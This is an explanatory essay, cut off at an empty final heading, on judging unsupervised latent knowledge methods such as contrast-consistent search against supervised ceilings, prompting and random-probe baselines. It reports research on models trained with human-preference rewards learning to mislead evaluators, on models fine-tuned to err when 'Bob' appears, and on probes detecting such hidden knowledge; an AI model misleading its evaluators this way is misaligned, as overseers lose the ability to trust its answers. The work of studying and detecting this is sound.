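# Baselines and ceilings for judging unsupervised latent knowledge methods

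## What an unsupervised latent knowledge method claims to do

A language model is a neural network that learns a lot about the world by being trained to predict text, but its written answers do not always reflect what it has learned. An unsupervised latent knowledge method tries to recover this information without any correct answers to learn from. It looks for a pattern in the network's internal activity, or in how its predictions fit together, and uses that pattern to decide whether a statement is true. The best-known example is contrast-consistent search (CCS), from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022). *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) later introduced internal coherence maximization, which searches for a set of labels that predict one another well and do not contradict one another.

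People disagree about whether a language model "knows" anything. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) uses the word in a modest sense, assuming only that something in the model's weights causes it to make consistently successful predictions and that access to it would be useful.

Paul Christiano and his research organisation ARC set out the wider problem, called eliciting latent knowledge, in a 2021 report. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says that nobody has a surefire way to understand a trained system's beliefs, so if the system knows things that people don't, they can't be sure of getting that information out. The most common approach, according to the same page, is some variation on asking the model what it thinks.

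### Why do without labels

Asking a model would be enough to learn what it knows if training rewarded true answers, but training usually rewards a close substitute. A model trained to imitate human writing can reproduce misconceptions that are common in that writing. A model trained to earn high ratings can produce errors that the raters miss. Burns and colleagues attribute both failures to the training objective rather than to a lack of capability, so they doubt that larger models alone will fix them.

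In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the ratings problem on small models of the time. They took a model that answers questions about long reading passages and trained it further with a reward learned from human preferences. Then they paid 35 people to judge its answers, with three minutes for each question. After the extra training, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 9.4 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The correct answers came from annotators who had no time limit, so evaluators with more time would presumably have caught more errors.

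But better graders help only as long as somebody can tell what the right answer is. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, with reference answers from the experts who contributed the problems. They first marked several answers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong, then found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. Once the experts had corrected these, the model's answer was right in every one of those cases. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists recheck problems on which the grader had rejected every attempt by one leading model. In three sets drawn from public sources, the physicists traced 148 of 152 apparent model errors to the answer key, the question or the automatic grader. In some cases the grader had failed to recognise the right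 formula written in another form, but in others the answer key was wrong.

In these cases the experts could find the right answer by checking again. Where they can't, labels record what people believe, and a method trained on them may learn those beliefs instead of the facts. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) write in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that this problem may grow as models move into domains where human feedback is less reliable.

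Researchers can train an unsupervised method without labels, but they still need labels to test how well it works. They therefore test it on questions people can answer and hope that the result carries over to questions people can't. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) make this point about their own experiments in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, explaining that in a domain where experts really struggle, there would be no ground truth to measure progress against.

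### Activations, probes and two kinds of score

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers the model computes at one layer and one token position. It can have thousands of entries, and a person may be unable to interpret any of them individually.

A linear probe turns an activation into a score. It multiplies each entry of the activation by its own weight and adds up the products, usually with a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along that direction. So "training a probe" and "finding a direction" are nearly the same thing. Researchers keep probes this simple because, as *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) mentions, a more expressive probe can learn the task itself, and its success is then weak evidence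 about the model.

With golden labels (the correct answers supplied with a dataset), it is routine to find a direction by adjusting the weights until true statements score high and false ones score low. An unsupervised method must choose its direction by some other criterion.

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the resulting answer matches the golden label. On yes-no questions with equally many of each answer, guessing gets 50%. Accuracy depends on a threshold, the score above which a statement counts as true. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't need a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance, 1 means every true statement scores higher than every false one, and 0 means the reverse.

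Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies three of the five correctly, or 60%. With a threshold of 0.65, it classifies four correctly. The AUROC is 5/6, about 0.83, in both cases, because the true statement scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs. Mallen and colleagues note that any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order leaves AUROC unchanged.

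### Contrast-consistent search on one question

CCS starts by answering a yes-or-no question both ways to form a contrast pair. For "Are cats mammals?", an example from Burns and colleagues, the pair is "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one is true, and no one needs to know which. The model processes each version separately, and the researcher records the activation at the last token of each. The original experiments used last-layer activations unless stated otherwise. CCS does not use the model's own answer to the question.

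The two activations differ in at least two ways. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one text is true while the other is false. The first difference is glaring and useless, so CCS tries to remove it before looking for the second. It takes the average activation of all the "Yes" versions in the dataset and subtracts it from each of them, then does the same for the "No" versions with their own average. Both groups now centre on zero. This step needs a collection of questions, since with the cat question alone the average would equal the activation and nothing would remain. It also needs a mixture of right answers. If "Yes" were correct every time, truth and the word "Yes" would coincide, and the subtraction would take away the average trace of both. Whatever the final word does differently from one question to the next survives in any case. (Burns and colleagues also rescale the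 activations, which they call less essential.)

Next comes the probe. It computes a score for each activation and passes the score through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. CCS treats the output as the probability that the statement is true. Call it p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. At the start the weights are random and these probabilities mean nothing. Training adjusts the weights to reduce two penalties:

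consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. Assigning 0.5 to everything satisfies this, so CCS adds a confidence loss, which is zero only when at least one of the two probabilities is zero. Assigning 0 to everything would minimize the confidence loss alone, but the consistency loss penalizes it. The full CCS loss is the sum of the two, averaged over all contrast pairs.

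If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the consistency loss is 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.04, for a total of 0.05. Giving 0.5 to both produces a total loss of 0.25. A probe that ignores its input does best by outputting 0.4 every time, for a loss of 0.2. The loss is zero when the two probabilities are 1 and 0, in either order. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 are as inconsistent as 0.9 and 0.2 and just as far apart, but their total loss is only 0.02 because the confidence loss favours low values. Farquhar and colleagues call this downward bias unmotivated and use a symmetrical version of the loss in their experiments.

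Burns and colleagues train the probe from ten random starting points and keep the run with the lowest loss, so they don't need labels to choose it. The language model's weights never change.

To answer the question, CCS averages its two estimates of the probability that "Yes" is right:

½ [p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]

With 0.9 and 0.2, this gives 0.85. A value above 0.5 counts as one answer and a value below 0.5 as the other. The loss does not determine which answer means "yes", so that has to be determined another way.

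Burns and colleagues argue that this procedure should find truth because truth obeys the logic of negation and few other features inside a model are likely to do so. Their argument is open to serious question, because Farquhar and colleagues prove that arbitrary yes-no features of the questions can satisfy the loss equally well.

### Four claims behind one accuracy

Suppose a CCS probe answers 85 of 100 held-out questions correctly. As Garg points out about probes in general, a raw score can only be interpreted against a floor and a ceiling, and the same score can mean different things on different data. The score is even harder to interpret here because readers tend to take it as support for four separate claims, each of which needs its own comparison on the same model and the same questions.

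| Claim | Comparison that tests it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The activations contain the answer | Supervised ceiling: a comparable probe trained with golden labels | Even the supervised probe scores near chance |
| The method adds something to the model's own output | Prompting the model with the same questions | Prompting scores as high or higher |
| The training objective adds something to simpler ways of finding a direction | Random probes, and principal component analysis (PCA) on contrast differences | A random or PCA direction scores about as high |
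| The direction follows truth when truth and other features part | Datasets in which truth and another feature call for different answers | The probe's answers follow the other feature |

CCS can work only if a probe trained with labels on the same activations would be accurate, as Burns and colleagues state. The model must be able to judge the statement and must actually do so while processing the text. If the supervised probe also fails, a poor CCS score is no evidence against the CCS objective. If the supervised probe succeeds, the gap between its accuracy and that of CCS shows roughly how much accuracy is lost by not having labels. Even a high ceiling from the supervised probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe decodes, as Garg points out.

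The obvious alternative to CCS is prompting, which means giving the model the question as text and taking its preferred answer, either with no worked examples (zero-shot) or after several (few-shot). If prompting is as accurate as CCS, then CCS's accuracy gives no reason to think its probe has reached anything hidden. However, Mallen and colleagues observe that a method no more accurate than existing sources can still be useful if its errors fall on different questions from theirs.

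The claim about the objective is easy to overlook because CCS combines the objective with contrast pairs and mean subtraction. The two halves of a contrast pair differ only in the answer, and mean subtraction removes the average effect of the answer word. Much of the systematic difference that remains may well concern truth, even before training. PCA on contrast differences finds the direction along which the differences between the halves vary most, without using the consistency or confidence loss. A random probe has randomly drawn weights and no training. Only what CCS achieves beyond these two baselines can be credited to its losses.

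Ordinary accuracy can't test the remaining claim, which is about truth itself. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) restates a distinction from the 2021 report between a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. An accurate translator and a simulator agree on every question that people answer correctly, so they get the same score on a dataset of such questions, however large it is.

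A useful test therefore needs cases where the truth differs from other features that a probe might track. Farquhar and colleagues add a sentence to each movie review saying that a character called Alice thinks the review is positive or that she thinks it is negative, chosen at random. They can then score a probe against both the review's actual sentiment and Alice's opinion. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separates correctness from the model's own judgement of its answer. In one example, the model gives 14 × 14 as 197 and, when asked, endorses that answer. Lu compares wrong answers that the model endorses with correct answers that it rejects. A direction for correctness should rank the rejected correct answers higher, while a direction for self-judgement should rank the endorsed wrong answers higher. Both designs require researchers to identify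 the competing feature beforehand and to know the right answers, so neither can be run on questions that everybody unknowingly gets wrong, which are the kind of questions people want these methods for.

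## Comparing against what the model says when prompted

Training a probe has little point if asking the model gives the same answers more easily. But there are several ways to ask, which use different amounts of information and can differ in accuracy by more than ten percentage points on the same questions. How good a probe looks depends a lot on which one a researcher compares it with.

### Four ways to prompt a model

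A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so in zero-shot prompting the researcher can read off its preferred answer without letting it write anything:

s = log P("Yes" | question) − log P("No" | question)

The answer counts as "Yes" if s is above zero. Canavan and colleagues use this difference as the score for all their prompting methods. Some datasets have answers several words long, and longer answers usually have a lower total probability, so Burns and colleagues average the log-probability over the tokens in each answer.

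Models often lean towards one answer whatever the question is. Suppose the scores on four questions are 3.0, 2.2, 1.4 and 0.6, and the right answers are Yes, Yes, No and No. Zero-shot prompting predicts "Yes" whenever the score is above zero, so it answers "Yes" every time and gets two right, even though the two Yes questions have the highest scores. Calibrated zero-shot replaces the threshold of zero with a number γ that makes half of the predictions "Yes". In this example, any γ between 1.4 and 2.2 gets all four right.

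Calibration needs no labels for individual questions, but it needs a whole set of questions and assumes that both answers are equally common. This assumption was correct for Burns and colleagues because they had balanced their datasets. With 90 "Yes" questions and 10 "No" questions, forcing an even split would limit accuracy to 60% even if the ranking were perfect. AUROC doesn't require calibration because it doesn't use a threshold.

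Few-shot prompting can also be done without golden labels. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi et al., 2026) draws examples from the training set, marks half of them "True" and half "False" at random, and then compares the probabilities of the two answers as before. Many of the example answers are wrong, but the examples still show what the task is and which words count as an answer. In the paper's main experiments, this recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many golden labels. However, on a task about guessing an author's gender, it did significantly worse than zero-shot prompting.

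| Procedure | Questions it uses | Labels it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | The test question | None |
| Calibrated zero-shot | The test question and an unlabelled set for placing the threshold | None, but it assumes both answers are equally common |
| Few-shot, random labels | The test question and a few unlabelled examples | None |
| Few-shot, golden labels | The test question and a few examples | A correct answer for each example |
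| CCS | The test question and an unlabelled training set | None for training the probe |

Canavan and colleagues treat zero-shot and random-label few-shot prompting as baselines and golden few-shot prompting as a ceiling. This seems right. If CCS scores below golden few-shot prompting, that may only mean labels help. Scoring below random-label prompting is a more serious problem, because that method also works without labels and doesn't require access to the model's activations.

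### Contrast-consistent search against zero-shot prompting

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models that are now several generations old. Their ten datasets cover review sentiment, news topics, whether one sentence follows from another, story endings, general yes-no questions and physical common sense. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset (one had only 500), with equal numbers of each answer, and kept 40% for testing. They wrote or borrowed about nine prompts per dataset and averaged the results across them.

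Two of the models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, learned to fill in blanks rather than continue a text, so they are hard to prompt zero-shot. Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned both on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. They then used the difference between the "follows" and "contradicts" probabilities as the score. The "zero-shot" baseline for these two models therefore depends on labelled training on a related task, and CCS used the same fine-tuned models.

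| Model | Zero-shot | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | CCS minus calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 60.1 | 64.3 | 62.1 | −2.2 |
| DeBERTa | 68.6 | 76.3 | 78.5 | +2.2 |
| GPT-J | 53.2 | 56.0 | 61.7 | +5.7 |
| T5 | 55.4 | 58.8 | 71.5 | +12.7 |
| UnifiedQA | 76.8 | 80.4 | 82.1 | +1.7 |
| Mean of these five | 62.8 | 67.2 | 71.2 | +4.0 |
| T0 (left out of the mean) | 87.9 | 90.5 | 77.6 | −12.9 |

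CCS beats plain zero-shot prompting by 8.4 points on average and calibrated zero-shot by 4.0, so about half of its advantage disappears when prompting uses a better threshold.

Most of the remaining advantage comes from T5, which accounts for 12.7 of the 20.1 points in the five margins combined, or about 63%. The average margin over the other four models is a little under 2 points. Burns and colleagues put the standard error of their averages at no more than about 0.8 points, but that figure only covers the choice of questions. Variation between models matters more for predicting whether CCS would beat prompting on a new model. Treating the five margins as a sample gives their 4-point average a standard error of about 2.5 points.

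Burns and colleagues left T0 out of the average because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test questions. This is a fair reason, since T0 may have memorised answers, but including it would have cut the average margin to 1.2 points. Burns and colleagues kept UnifiedQA, whose training included one of the ten datasets, because they didn't expect the overlap to make an important difference.

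UnifiedQA and T0 both started as versions of T5. Their developers then trained UnifiedQA to answer questions and T0 to follow prompts for many different tasks. The margin for CCS falls from +12.7 on T5 to +1.7 on UnifiedQA and −12.9 on T0. Three models are too few to establish a trend, especially when one of them was trained on the test questions. But we would expect this pattern if CCS mostly makes up for a model's lack of training in answering questions, since it would then help less on models with a lot of that training.

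CCS's accuracy also varies less across prompts, with an average standard deviation of 3.2 points, against 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot. However, CCS trains on all of a dataset's prompts together, whereas zero-shot prompting uses one at a time. Averaging the zero-shot scores over the same nine or so prompts would be a fairer comparison and might remove some of the difference. The 6.1-point spread is also larger than CCS's average margin, so a well-chosen prompt could be enough to beat CCS on some datasets, although choosing it by its accuracy would require labels.

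The comparison has no few-shot baseline, probably because few-shot prompting normally needs golden labels and the experiment was meant to do without them. Prompting with random labels would have avoided that need. Burns and colleagues cite earlier work which found that wrong labels in the examples often do little harm, but they cite it when discussing a different experiment.

Results from later models give some evidence of how this baseline would have performed. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports CCS results on Meta's Llama models for three datasets: GSM8K (marking solutions to school maths problems), TruthfulQA (judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions) and Alpaca (choosing the better of two assistant responses). CCS scored 67%, 63% and 53%, compared with about 48%, 60% and 50% for zero-shot prompting. The CCS figures are the best over all layers,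 which favours CCS. Shrivastava and colleagues found that four examples with random labels improved on zero-shot prompting by about 10 points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA. The two groups formatted their prompts differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Even so, CCS's 3-point gain on TruthfulQA looks small next to the 13 points from examples with random labels.

### How a poor prompt weakens the baseline

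A poor prompt, even an accidental one, lowers the baseline and makes any other method look better by comparison. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes its zero-shot prompt as highly optimized, but its zero-shot accuracy was often no better than guessing. Shrivastava and colleagues later noticed that the prompts ended with a space.

The space at the end of the prompt matters because Llama models usually tokenize a word together with the space before it, so " Paris" is a single token. A separate space token is therefore rare in training, except before a number. Given "The capital of France is", the model continues with "Paris", but with a space at the end, it continues with a distance in kilometres. In the experiments, the most likely next tokens were mostly numbers instead of words. The mistake was easy to miss because "True" and "False" still had some probability, so comparing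 them still produced an answer. Removing the space improved zero-shot prompting slightly and random-label prompting more.

The discrepancy was bigger on the author-gender task, where the model has to say which of two blog posts a man wrote. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reported about 65% for zero-shot prompting, while Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75%. With many golden labels in the prompt, they measured about 78%, compared with 80% in the original paper. The gap between the baseline and the ceiling therefore shrank from about 15 points to about 3. Internal coherence maximization had scored about 80%, which is 15 points above the original baseline but only 5 above the new one.

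Shrivastava and colleagues aren't sure what caused the difference, and suggest the prompt format only as a partial explanation. They also point out that the same format may have lowered the scores of internal coherence maximization, but they couldn't rerun the method successfully to check. So the corrected baseline shows that the original gap was unreliable, but the true gap is still unknown.

Adding up the probabilities of the two answer words is one way to catch this kind of error. If the total is tiny, the model is predicting something other than an answer, and the prompt needs work. The check requires no labels, so even a strictly unsupervised comparison can include it.

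Another weakness of all these baselines, however carefully the prompt is written, is that they use the model's immediate answer. Canavan and colleagues, for example, don't let the model reason in writing before it answers, and they use pretrained models without further training as assistants. This keeps the comparison with probes simple, but people who want a current model to solve a maths problem correctly would normally let it work the problem out. A probe that beats the immediate answer may still do worse than ordinary use of the same model.

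### When the output is misleading

Burns and colleagues have a good reply to much of this. They mainly wanted a method that works when a model outputs something false, not one that outperforms truthful outputs. If a model is already answering as well as it can, a probe may have nothing left to add, so a tie with prompting would not be a failure.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested whether CCS stays accurate when the prompt encourages a model to answer incorrectly. Each prompt began with a list of absurd questions and answers, which said, for example, that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon and that people in the United States live for 10 years. The list was meant to make the model imitate the bad answers. On UnifiedQA, calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

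The UnifiedQA result is the one we would hope for, but it was the only one of the six models on which prompting accuracy fell sharply. On GPT-J, prompting accuracy rose from 56.0% to 59.2%. On DeBERTa, it fell slightly, from 76.3% to 75.5%, while CCS accuracy fell from 78.5% to 75.4%, leaving the two about equal.

The result on UnifiedQA also depends on where the probe gets its activations. The CCS figures above come from the model's encoder, which processes the input text, rather than its decoder, which produces the answer. When Burns and colleagues used decoder activations, CCS accuracy dropped from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as much as prompting accuracy did. The training objective was the same in both cases, so the robustness seems to come from taking activations from an earlier stage of the model.

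It isn't clear that the prefix made the model imitate falsehoods. In a footnote, Burns and colleagues say that models behaved similarly when the answers in the prefix were correct, and that the prefix may have reduced accuracy simply because it was unlike the text the model was used to. They also looked at UnifiedQA's likeliest next tokens on film reviews. The top two were "positive" and "negative", the two possible answers, but when the prefix was added the likeliest tokens were irrelevant, and many were numbers because several answers in the prefix contained numbers. Burns and colleagues read this as some evidence of imitation. But the stray space in the Llama prompts had much the same effect, and it contained no falsehoods to imitate. The safer conclusion is that CCS on one model's encoder withstood a change to the prompt that disrupted the model's answer format.

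Another of their experiments avoids the prefix. They gave product reviews to a DeBERTa model without the MNLI fine-tuning, placing the word "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the prompt instead of at the end. CCS, reading the activation at the last token, reached 93.7% accuracy, while the model's calibrated output at the same token reached 71.6%. This is decent evidence that CCS does more than copy the output at the position it reads. It is weaker evidence about how CCS compares with prompting, since the natural way to question a model like DeBERTa is to blank out the answer word and let the model fill it in.

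Mallen and colleagues later built a more direct test by fine-tuning models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They therefore knew when the output would be wrong and what the right answer was. Linear probes on the middle layers usually still tracked the right answer. Beating the model's output is easy in a setting like this, so the other comparisons matter more.

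### Equal accuracy with different errors

A probe that only ties with prompting can still be useful if, as Mallen and colleagues point out, its errors fall on different questions.

Suppose prompting and a probe each answer 70 out of 100 yes-no questions correctly. If they fail on the same 30, the probe adds nothing. If their errors are independent, both are right on about 49 questions, both are wrong on about 9, and they disagree on the other 42. On the 58 questions where they agree, the shared answer is right about 84% of the time. A user without any labels could therefore trust those answers more and check the rest. Fully independent errors are unlikely, since the probe and the output depend on the same network, but partial independence would still help.

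*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) looked for this in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, using questions from BoolQ (general yes-no questions from web searches), SciQ (science exam questions) and CREAK (true and false factual claims). It took a weighted average of the probabilities from the probe and from the output, choosing the weight with 500 validation examples. The combination beat the probe alone in four of six cases. The largest gain was for GPT-J on SciQ, where the output scored 84.1%, the probe 88.6% and the combination 90.5%. The other three gains were below one point. These probes learned from golden labels, so the experiment supports Mallen and colleagues' argument about probes in general but does not show that CCS makes usefully different errors.

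Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to know why probes and outputs disagree. Some earlier researchers had taken a probe's higher accuracy as a sign that the model knew the truth and was outputting something else. If so, the probe should be confidently right and the output confidently wrong on many questions. Liu and colleagues call this pattern "deception", in quotation marks because they make no claim about intentions. They found few such cases on BoolQ and SciQ. More often, the output was confidently wrong while the probe was unsure, or each did better on a different group of questions.

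CREAK was the exception. It had a significant number of "deception" cases, but the probe also made many errors. Both models' outputs were close to chance on this dataset (50.4% for GPT-J, against 71.0% for its probe). But Liu and colleagues used a single prompt template for each experiment, and they think better prompts probably exist, especially for CREAK. Some of the apparent hidden knowledge there may again be due to a weak prompt.

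Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' overall advantage to better calibration. Here, calibration means that answers given a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time, not that a threshold has been shifted. The probes' better calibration isn't surprising, because they had trained on many labelled examples of the task while the model answered zero-shot. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs too, its outputs beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, and lost by 1.7 on BoolQ.

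In a talk on *Cognitive Dissonance*, Stephen Casper mentioned unpublished experiments that trained the probe with a contrast-consistency objective instead of labels. The fine-tuned model again did better, but this time the comparison was unfair to the probe, because only the fine-tuned model had labels. A fair comparison with CCS would let prompting use the same unlabelled questions as the probe, either to set a threshold or as examples with random labels.

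## Comparing against random directions

Training may add little to a probe's accuracy, even if the probe beats prompting. Much of the accuracy of CCS may come from contrast pairs and mean subtraction, and testing a random probe on the same activations shows how much accuracy they give without training. Burns and colleagues didn't run this test, but Fabien Roger did in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), and the random probes averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets.

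### Running the comparison

One can draw a random probe by sampling a weight from a normal distribution for each entry of the activation, then dividing the weights by the length of the vector they form. The resulting unit vector is equally likely to point in any direction, whereas drawing each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 would favour the diagonals. CCS training already starts from random weights of length one, so Roger used the untrained starting probes.

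The probe's constant has no effect on its answers. The CCS estimate ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)] is above 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is greater than p⁻. Both probabilities use the same weights w and the same constant, so the answer depends only on the sign of

w · (φ⁺ − φ⁻)

where φ⁺ and φ⁻ are the two activations after mean subtraction. A random probe therefore sorts the questions by which side of a random plane their contrast differences fall on.

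Everything else should match the method under test: the layer, the token position, the test questions, and the rule for deciding which side of the plane means "Yes". The researcher draws many random probes, perhaps 1,000, and reports their average accuracy and the share that did at least as well as the trained probe.

The comparison should include the spread of the random probes' scores as well as their average. Suppose random probes average 70% and CCS scores 78%. If nearly all the random probes score between 66% and 74%, CCS has found a direction that chance would rarely produce. If they range from 50% to 90%, many of them may beat CCS.

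### Sign ambiguity and the level of chance

Flipping the sign of every weight in a probe reverses all its answers, so a probe with 80% accuracy becomes one with 20%. The CCS loss doesn't favour the accurate version, a problem called sign ambiguity. Burns and colleagues deal with it by scoring both versions on the test set and keeping the higher accuracy.

Burns and colleagues also describe a way to determine a probe's sign without labels, at least in principle. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one should be true and the other false. The claim that both are true must then be false, so the side it falls on is the "false" side. This only works if the model can judge combined statements, and they didn't use it for their reported accuracies.

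Using labels only to choose a probe's sign adds little supervision when the probe is accurate, because nine labelled questions would almost always be enough to find the right sign for a probe with 95% accuracy. For a probe with 55% accuracy, a majority vote over nine questions would give the right sign only about 62% of the time.

Choosing the sign on the test set does raise the level of chance, however. Most of the test sets in the original CCS experiments had 400 questions, with equal numbers of each answer. On a set like that, the accuracy of pure guessing has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Keeping the better sign turns 48% into 52%, so every deviation from 50% counts as a gain. A normally distributed quantity is on average about 0.8 standard deviations from its mean, which gives an expected accuracy of

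50% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 52%

With only 40 test questions, choosing the better sign on those questions gives pure noise an expected accuracy of about 56%. Choosing the better sign also inflates AUROC, to an expected value of about 0.52 for pure noise on 200 true and 200 false statements. The random probes therefore need the same sign rule as the trained one. If a researcher chooses the trained probe's sign on separate validation questions but the random probes' signs on the test questions, only the random probes' scores are inflated.

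Without the flip, random probes would average exactly 50% on any dataset, because each direction and its opposite are equally likely and their accuracies add up to 100%. An average of 75% after the flip means that, on average, random directions land 25 points from 50%, either above or below. Guessing on 400 questions would put them only 2 points away, so flipping guesses can't explain a 75% average.

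### Why an untrained probe can be accurate

The shape of the data explains this. Suppose the contrast differences form two round clouds of points, one for questions where "Yes" is right and one for questions where "No" is right. Each cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their centres are 4 apart.

The best direction runs from one centre to the other. Each centre is then 2 standard deviations from the midpoint, so the accuracy is Φ(2), or about 98%, where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations. A direction at an angle θ to the best one captures only part of the separation:

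accuracy = Φ(2 |cos θ|)

The absolute value accounts for the sign flip. For a random direction in d dimensions, cos θ has a root-mean-square size of 1/√d, so accuracy depends heavily on how many dimensions the clouds fill.

| Dimensions the clouds fill | Typical size of cos θ | Accuracy at that angle | Accuracy of the best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.03 | 52.5% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 58% | 98% |
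| 10 | 0.32 | 74% | 98% |

Activations can have 1,024 entries and still vary in only ten dimensions. The random probe also has weights for the other 1,014 dimensions, but the activations don't vary along those, so the extra weights don't affect how the probe sorts the questions.

Averaging the accuracy over all random directions, instead of taking a typical angle, gives about 69% for ten dimensions and 75% for five. Real clouds aren't round, so we can't conclude that the activations behind Roger's result vary in five dimensions. But high random scores suggest that much of the variation in the contrast differences lies along a few directions, and that the right answer is closely related to at least one of them. Luck is unlikely to explain such scores, because if the clouds filled all 1,024 dimensions, even the best of ten million random probes would probably reach only about 63%.

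### Random probes on UnifiedQA and GPT-J

Roger tested two of the models from the original CCS experiments, UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using ten random seeds. For each model, the experiments included only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. CCS and supervised probes both scored higher than lucky random probes would be expected to. Ten seeds are enough for a rough average but too few to show whether one random probe in a hundred would match CCS.

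The 90% filter is reasonable for studying how CCS behaves when the answer is clearly present in the activations. It also favours random probes, because a dataset passes only if its two clouds are far apart. In the ten-dimensional example, moving the clouds closer together until the best direction scores 80% lowers the accuracy of a typical random direction from 74% to about 60%. So the gap between the 75% and the 71.2% that CCS averaged in the original experiments doesn't show that CCS does worse than random. The 71.2% covers five models and all ten datasets, including many combinations that would fail the filter.

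In the comments on Roger's post, a member of the CCS team agreed that future work should compare against random probes and that 50% is a misleading baseline. They disputed the description of CCS as better than random but "not by a huge margin", because going from 75% to 95% cuts errors by a factor of five. That is correct, but an untrained probe already gets 25 of the 45 points above 50%. A user of the probe cares about the remaining errors, while someone judging the CCS objective should credit it only with the last 20 points.

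The reply also expresses doubt that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. UnifiedQA was trained to answer questions, which may make the difference between right and wrong answers unusually prominent in its activations. This doubt seems fair, and it's a good reason to measure the random baseline for each model and dataset instead of reusing the 75% figure.

### Twenty directions with similar accuracy

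If random directions can do fairly well, there may be many directions that do very well. Roger looked for them with recursive CCS, an idea from Nora Belrose. It trains a CCS probe, then a second whose direction must be orthogonal (at right angles) to the first, then a third orthogonal to both, and so on. On UnifiedQA, with one probe for all the datasets together, accuracy fell only from 92% to 91% when the first direction was excluded. Average accuracy decreased only slightly over 20 rounds.

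So a high score doesn't show that CCS has found the one direction in which the model represents truth. Collin Burns suggested that truth might be one of only a few truth-like features in a model, in which case a little extra information would pick it out. Roger argues that the search would be harder, because combinations of the 20 directions often work too, and just choosing which directions to include takes 20 yes-or-no choices.

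The member of the CCS team accepts that the direction isn't unique but doubts that the 20 probes represent different features. If two clusters of points are far apart in a space with many dimensions, many different planes will separate them. For example, if every true statement is at (1, 1) and every false one is at (−1, −1), either the horizontal or the vertical coordinate is enough to classify them perfectly. The two directions are orthogonal, but they classify every statement the same way.

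Roger also tried removing the direction from the average activation of false statements to the average activation of true ones, which requires golden labels to find. After its removal, CCS and supervised probes both fell to about 50% accuracy. In the tiny example, this is like removing the diagonal, which leaves every point at (0, 0). The member of the CCS team took the result as a sign that there is just one truth-like feature.

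However, another commenter built artificial data in which two separate dimensions each helped predict the answer, and removing the difference between the averages also ruined linear classification. So we can't infer from the removal result whether there is one feature or several. Roger agreed that the effect isn't specific to neural networks, though it doesn't occur in every dataset.

A more direct test would check how often the 20 probes agree on each question. If three probes with 91% accuracy made independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time, and a vote among 20 would be almost perfect. One commenter suggested combining the probes. Roger expected little improvement, because training a linear probe with labels should already find the best combination, while another commenter thought that averaging would often help on new questions. Nobody in the discussion reported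 trying this. If supervised probes on the same activations are well short of perfect, I would lean towards thinking that the 20 probes' errors overlap heavily, but confirming this would require measuring their agreement.

Many directions work, but when Roger trained CCS ten times on the same dataset from different starting points, it found roughly the same direction each time, at least where its accuracy was high. Even a cosine similarity of 0.4 is about 13 times the typical value for two random directions in UnifiedQA's 1,024 dimensions. This consistency is some evidence that training does more than stop at the nearest direction that works, but it isn't evidence that the resulting direction represents truth, since training could just as consistently settle on some other feature.

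### Setting the sign on one group and testing on another

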